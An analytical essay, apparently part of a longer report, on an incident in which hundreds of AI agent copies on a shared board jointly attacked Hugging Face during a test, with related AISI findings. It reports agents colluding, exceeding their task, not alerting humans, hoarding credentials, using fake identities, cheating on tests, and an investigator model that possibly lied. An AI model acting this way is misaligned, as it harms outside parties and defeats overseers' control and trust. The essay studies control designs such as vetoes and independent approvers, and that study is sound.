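The agents also shared their training. OpenAI trained some of its models to work together through an official tool, and later found that in rare cases they had also learned to use improvised channels, which training had rewarded. Every copy of the research model could therefore enter the test with the same tendency, however well OpenAI separated the copies after training.

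The agents' similarity probably helped them cooperate. New arrivals understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because the agents were the same or similar models doing similar work. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of passing. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, the remedy that Lamport and colleagues had described for traitorous generals.

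Plotting against their own army is harder for people, because they have to find one another and anyone they approach may report them. A human conspiracy of 700 would be very unlikely to avoid informers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Many recognized that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 agents' records found three to six that considered alerting a person and none that did.

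However, the copies did not all behave alike, and only 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started were on the board. Impossible tasks led many of them to take part, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there were ones no model had solved. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to take part.

This is somewhat reassuring for a company that gives its agents varied work, but less so for an army or a power company. If every substation had its own copy of one model, a severe electricity shortage could make an instruction such as keeping every customer supplied impossible for all of the copies to follow in the same hour. An enemy attack could do the same to the copies at an army's bases. The copies might then start looking for forbidden solutions at about the same time.

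A few agents did refuse. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, but the attack went on without it. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. A third vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person. The third agent's scruples were narrow, since it had made two of the attack's breakthroughs, but its veto stopped the email because the agent that proposed it had agreed to wait for objections.

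The table shows why it matters whether a refusal counts as a veto. It assumes ten sites each run a copy of the same model, and each copy has a 90% chance of accepting a harmful proposal from another copy.

| What the proposal needs | Chance it goes ahead if copies decide independently | Chance it goes ahead if copies all decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| Six of the ten sites to join | 99.8% | 90% |
| All ten sites to approve | 35% | 90% |

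Dividing control among ten sites gives almost no protection when the AI copy at each site is likely to go along, even if the copies decide independently. Requiring all ten to approve an action lets a single refusal block it, which helps even when refusals are rare, but only if the copies don't all make the same choice. The 90% figure is close to the share of agents that joined the attack, but those agents were taking a hacking test with safeguards off. Nobody has measured the figure for a model that runs substations, and it could be far lower.

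*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) works through a small model by hand and finds that dividing permissions among agents does not by itself limit what they can do together, but that requiring a different agent's approval could help. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that the approver should be a person or an agent running a different AI model.

Even different models may share a weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on its simulated networks over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, it found 19 cases in which an agent took action involving real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer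 rejected it. AISI said that no agent had escaped from its test environment and that it had found no evidence of real harm.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in another set of AISI tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If these attempts were independent, both models would cheat on the same task only about 1% of the time, so pairing them would be worthwhile. But an impossible task could lead both to cheat, which would make the real figure higher.

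Sites with their own copies of a model can keep working when they lose contact with the center. A power company could block needless connections between sites, keep safety limits out of the AI's reach, give each copy a direct line to a human operator, and train the model to use that line. Some of the agents that thought of reporting the attack saw no way to reach anyone, though they did not look hard.

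### Tests on simulated industrial networks

The agents attacked ordinary computers connected to the internet. AISI has separately studied whether AI could attack industrial equipment, using a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the test as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed the test. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In results AISI published in spring 2026, a newer version became the first model to complete the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

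AISI's simulated networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with access to them. A real intruder would first have to get in, and might then face staff who notice the intrusion, disconnect the network and run the equipment by hand. But agents can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 97% of the time. On a defended network, however, the first failure might alert the staff and cause later attempts to fail.

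Newer models are probably better at this. The security company Irregular tested one of them on other kinds of targets and concluded that it could consistently find and exploit serious flaws (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which suggests that good defenses still helped.

### Whether the attack was a precursor to takeover

The agents were trying to get a passing score, not power, but they collected access and credentials along the way. Of the 100 agents in the busiest hour, 66 showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials beyond any immediate use. This shows that an agent with a harmless goal can seek control as a means to it. The incident involved no weapons or power plants, however, so it is weak evidence about what agents would do with an army.

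The independent investigation also had limits. OpenAI set its dates, agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had six days and more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Using the model this way resembles using a safety controller that runs the same program as the equipment it checks. Readers of the version on LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to all of these terms, and one argued against calling the investigation independent.

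Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. In a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A LessWrong reader likewise saw a long-predicted pattern, in which capable agents pursue a dull goal by cooperating, deceiving and ignoring what their users wanted. Cotra had imagined rogue agents taking control of an AI company as a step toward takeover. The agents that took over a cluster at OpenAI got a small part of the way there, apparently without aiming to control the company.

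Others put more of the blame on the test. Several LessWrong readers pointed out that it told agents to hack and gave many of them tasks they could not complete. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers together. In a test OpenAI created after the attack, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the company's public products. Steckler takes such escapes seriously but doubts that they lead to the overthrow of governments by force.

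OpenAI convincingly explains why the attack happened in July, but its explanation is less reassuring about the future, because impossible tasks are common in real work, companies want persistent agents, and many now run them in groups. Takeover would be a much larger step. It would require agents that sought lasting control, for its own sake or for some other goal, and people who had given them enough weapons or infrastructure to keep it.

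OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The warning would have helped only if the team had then stopped the agents, and the staff who received the alert on 27 June did not stop them.
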